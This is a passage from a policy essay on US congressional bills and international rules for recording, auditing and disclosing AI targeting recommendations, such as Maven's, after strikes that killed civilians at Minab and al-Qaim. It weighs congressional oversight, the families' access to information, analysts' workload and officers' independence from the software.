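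The other three are mainly about weapons, according to Just Security's comparison. Adam Schiff's bill covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It would require a designated commander to answer for each engagement or class of engagements, and systems that distinguish what the machine did from what the person did. Investigators need that same distinction for decision support, but his bill applies it to weapons. The words "or class" could also let one commander answer for a thousand strikes on the first day of a war.

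Elissa Slotkin's bill would not put a Maven recommendation on record. It consists almost entirely of three bans: on using AI to launch nuclear weapons, on using it to monitor people in the United States, and on autonomous weapons that kill without appropriate human judgment. The defense secretary could waive the third ban in extraordinary circumstances if the weapon made no more errors than trained people.

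Chris Coons and Jack Reed proposed a bill that would set up certification and testing for AI-enabled autonomous weapons and sort AI capabilities by how much human judgment they need. The bill matters most politically, because Reed is the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee and, as Liang reports, the Republican majority accepted a text that largely follows it.

### The House version and the bill's prospects

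The House took nearly the opposite approach, with a plan to extend Directive 3000.09 to decision support, which would plainly include target ranking. Just Security reports that the new policy would have to address auditability and traceability. But the Pentagon would write the policy, and could decide that a list of who logged in counts as an audit trail. Negotiators could get a much stronger law by combining the House's coverage with the Senate committee's record-keeping requirement.

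These rules may not become law. The House passed its version of the annual defense authorization bill by only 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, and Democrats objected to the war in Iran, not to the rules on AI (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). House Republicans also tied the bill to a disputed measure on voter identification. In the Senate, an attempt to bring the committee's bill to the floor won 50 votes to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 it needed. *FY2027 NDAA* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) gives these figures and calculates that since the 1970s Congress has enacted the annual bill an average of 45 days into the fiscal year; 5 December 2026 was 65 days into the new one.

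At the end of November, Congress was still negotiating the final version of the defence bill (Huber 2026, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?*). Senator Tim Kaine expected it to be settled together with defence spending (Defense Daily, *Kaine*), on which the two sides were far apart. In early December, a dozen senators wanted to remove provisions on cooperation with Israel (Yeni Şafak, *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*). In July, Just Security had described some AI safeguards as highly likely to become law in 2026. That is less certain now, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than six decades.

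If the bill dies, its backers will be in a better position to try again once the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, with Reed in line to chair the committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The president would still have to sign the bill, or Congress would have to override his veto.

### Logging rules outside the United States

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. For software that identifies people remotely by their faces, the log must show when someone used it, which database it searched, what image led to a match, and who checked the result. A similar rule would be good for software that recommends buildings as targets. But the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it does not require armies to keep the kind of records it requires of police who use facial recognition.

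The closest military equivalent is a political declaration that the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. It calls for military AI to have documentation that the states' own defence personnel can audit. It isn't binding, and an army could comply with it without showing the documentation to any outsider.

### Who would read the record

Someone outside the command has to be able to look for the record and understand it. The Senate committee's draft would create a central repository of incidents involving AI, including cases in which a system selected a target against the commander's intent, even if no attack followed. The committee took the repository from Kelly's bill but left out a useful requirement for a classified briefing to the defence committees, at least twice a year, on the trends and risks the repository revealed. Its draft requires only an annual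 report on how the Pentagon is administering the rules.

Someone also has to recognise an incident before it can enter the repository. At Minab, the commanders meant to hit a naval building but hit a school, so in a sense the selection was against their intent. But an official could blame the false label instead of the software and report nothing. At al-Qaim, Central Command found no error. Just Security found that most of the bills concentrate on technical failures and none of the Senate bills deals with investigating civilian harm to which AI contributed. A rule requiring a search of the targeting records after every credible report of civilian deaths would avoid this problem, because nobody would first have to decide that the software had failed.

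Such a rule depends on knowing which strikes harmed civilians, because even a perfect log of recommendations is of little use to an investigator who can't match its entries to civilian deaths. The Pentagon is losing the means to identify those strikes. Its inspector general found in May that money for the civilian harm data platform had ended.

The inspector general could read the logs, since the office already has broad access to the department's files. But the president can dismiss inspectors general, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's along with more than a dozen others. The Government Accountability Office is more independent, because the president can't dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term. However, its 2020 warning about the target database didn't prevent the error at Minab. The office can only recommend changes, so a committee would have to insist on them.

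Reviewing only the disasters would also distort the picture, because nobody would know how officers handled the recommendations that turned out well. A random sample would fix that with little work. A 1 percent sample of the 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the Iran war would be 130 files. If each file took one reviewer a day, five reviewers would finish in 26 working days.

The Dutch inquiry into an airstrike in Hawija, Iraq, is a model of full independence, but its findings came almost ten years after the attack. In June 2015 Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory there, and the explosion killed at least 70 civilians. The Dutch government acknowledged its role only in 2019, after journalists had reported it. A commission led by Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, then investigated and published its findings in January 2025. It had access to officials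 and secret documents, but not to video of the attack, which the defence ministry had said no longer existed. The ministry found the video later that year.

### Telling the public and the families

Families have the weakest claim under current rules. In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted principles on remedies for serious violations of human rights and the law of war. They give victims access to relevant information and call for public disclosure of the truth, as long as this doesn't cause further harm. The principles aren't binding, and a government can avoid them by denying that any violation occurred.

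The easiest improvement would be to add a column to the annual casualty report, as a witness suggested at September's congressional hearing. For each strike, the Pentagon would enter whether a system had proposed, ranked or flagged the target, or that it couldn't tell. Without that last option, a command with poor records would be tempted to enter "no".

Longer explanations could come later, by a fixed deadline. After an American aircraft attacked the hospital in Kunduz in October 2015, the military released a redacted investigation of more than 3,000 pages in less than seven months. By early December 2026, more than nine months had passed since the Minab strike. A deadline would stop officials from waiting until after an election, which some of Hegseth's advisers reportedly intended to do.

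Somebody other than the command should decide whether to extend the deadline. In 1992, Congress gave that power to a board of five private citizens for files on the assassination of President Kennedy. The board could order agencies to release records unless they gave clear and convincing evidence of harm, and only the president could overrule it. The documents were already about 30 years old, so judging the risk was easier than it would be during a war. But requiring officials to justify each delay would work just as well for a strike on a building that has already been destroyed.

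### The rules applied to Minab and al-Qaim

None of these proposals would apply to strikes that have already happened. If they had been in force, and officials had complied, they might have produced the following:

| Rule | Minab, February 2026 | Al-Qaim, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Records of target validation and the decision to engage | Investigators get part of the answer by April 2026, perhaps without the ranking | Perhaps nothing, if the software only detected the car |
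| Records of every recommendation | Investigators also get the ranking | Central Command can answer by the end of its 2024 inquiry |
| Incident repository | An entry, if someone counts overreliance on Maven as an incident | No entry, since Central Command found no error |
| A named commander for each engagement | Investigators get a name but no recommendation | The same |
| Classified briefings twice a year | Committee members can ask by August 2026 | Members can ask by August 2024 |
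| A column in the annual casualty report | The public gets a one-word answer around May 2027 | The family gets a one-word answer in July 2025 |

The pending bills would mostly help investigators inside the Pentagon. In the Minab case, those investigators already seem to know a good deal about what Maven did, so the bills would have added little. The families would have learned something only under the last rule, and none of the Senate bills appears to include it.

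The quickest way to get an answer about Minab is for a committee to demand the existing record. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that Democrats have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon. A subpoena in early 2027 could get the inquiry's findings to members within weeks, unless the administration fought it. For al-Qaim, a subpoena might only confirm that nobody kept the record.

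### Security, workload and defensive approval

The security argument is weakest against disclosure to a few cleared members of Congress, who already receive secrets at least as sensitive as a target ranking. But foreign spies would want to get hold of a central log, because it would connect thousands of American strikes to the sources behind them. Keeping the logs at each command, on the same protected networks as Maven, would add less risk because Maven already holds most of this information there.

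Closed disclosure has a different weakness, which is that members of Congress may learn the answer but be unable to repeat it. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the Intelligence Committee, warned that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how their government secretly interpreted its surveillance powers. He couldn't explain publicly what he meant, and the public found out two years later from Edward Snowden's leak. Committee briefings on Minab could help Congress fix the targeting process, but the families would still depend on a later public release.

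Software can save its own output and log which files an officer opened without taking any of her time, but writing down reasons would add to her work. If officers spent five minutes explaining each of the 13,000 strikes, the total would be about 1,083 hours over 38 days, or 28 to 29 hours a day, which four officers on eight-hour shifts could cover. The opening day would require more work, but planners had chosen most of those targets before the war and could have written the reasons then. If a launcher was about to drive away, the officer could dictate a sentence after the strike.

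The hardest objection to answer is that a log could make officers less independent. An officer who overrules the software already risks having to explain herself if the target later does harm, and a permanent record of her refusals would add to the pressure to follow it. A rule could reduce this pressure by requiring a reason for approvals as well as refusals, since following the software would no longer spare her an explanation.

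Aviation has dealt with a similar fear by separating learning from punishment. Since 1976, American pilots and controllers have been able to report their mistakes to a system run by NASA. NASA removes the names before sharing the reports, and the aviation regulator waives some penalties for people who report promptly. The Senate committee and Kelly want the new repository to follow this example. These protections would encourage an analyst to admit that she assumed Maven checked the age of a file.

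But a report without names can't establish who approved a strike. The military would need a separate strike record that keeps the names and is open only to investigators. Without it, officials could put their account of a strike like Minab into the confidential system and cite confidentiality as another reason not to answer questions about it. The military would also need a rule against punishing an analyst solely on the basis of her voluntary report.
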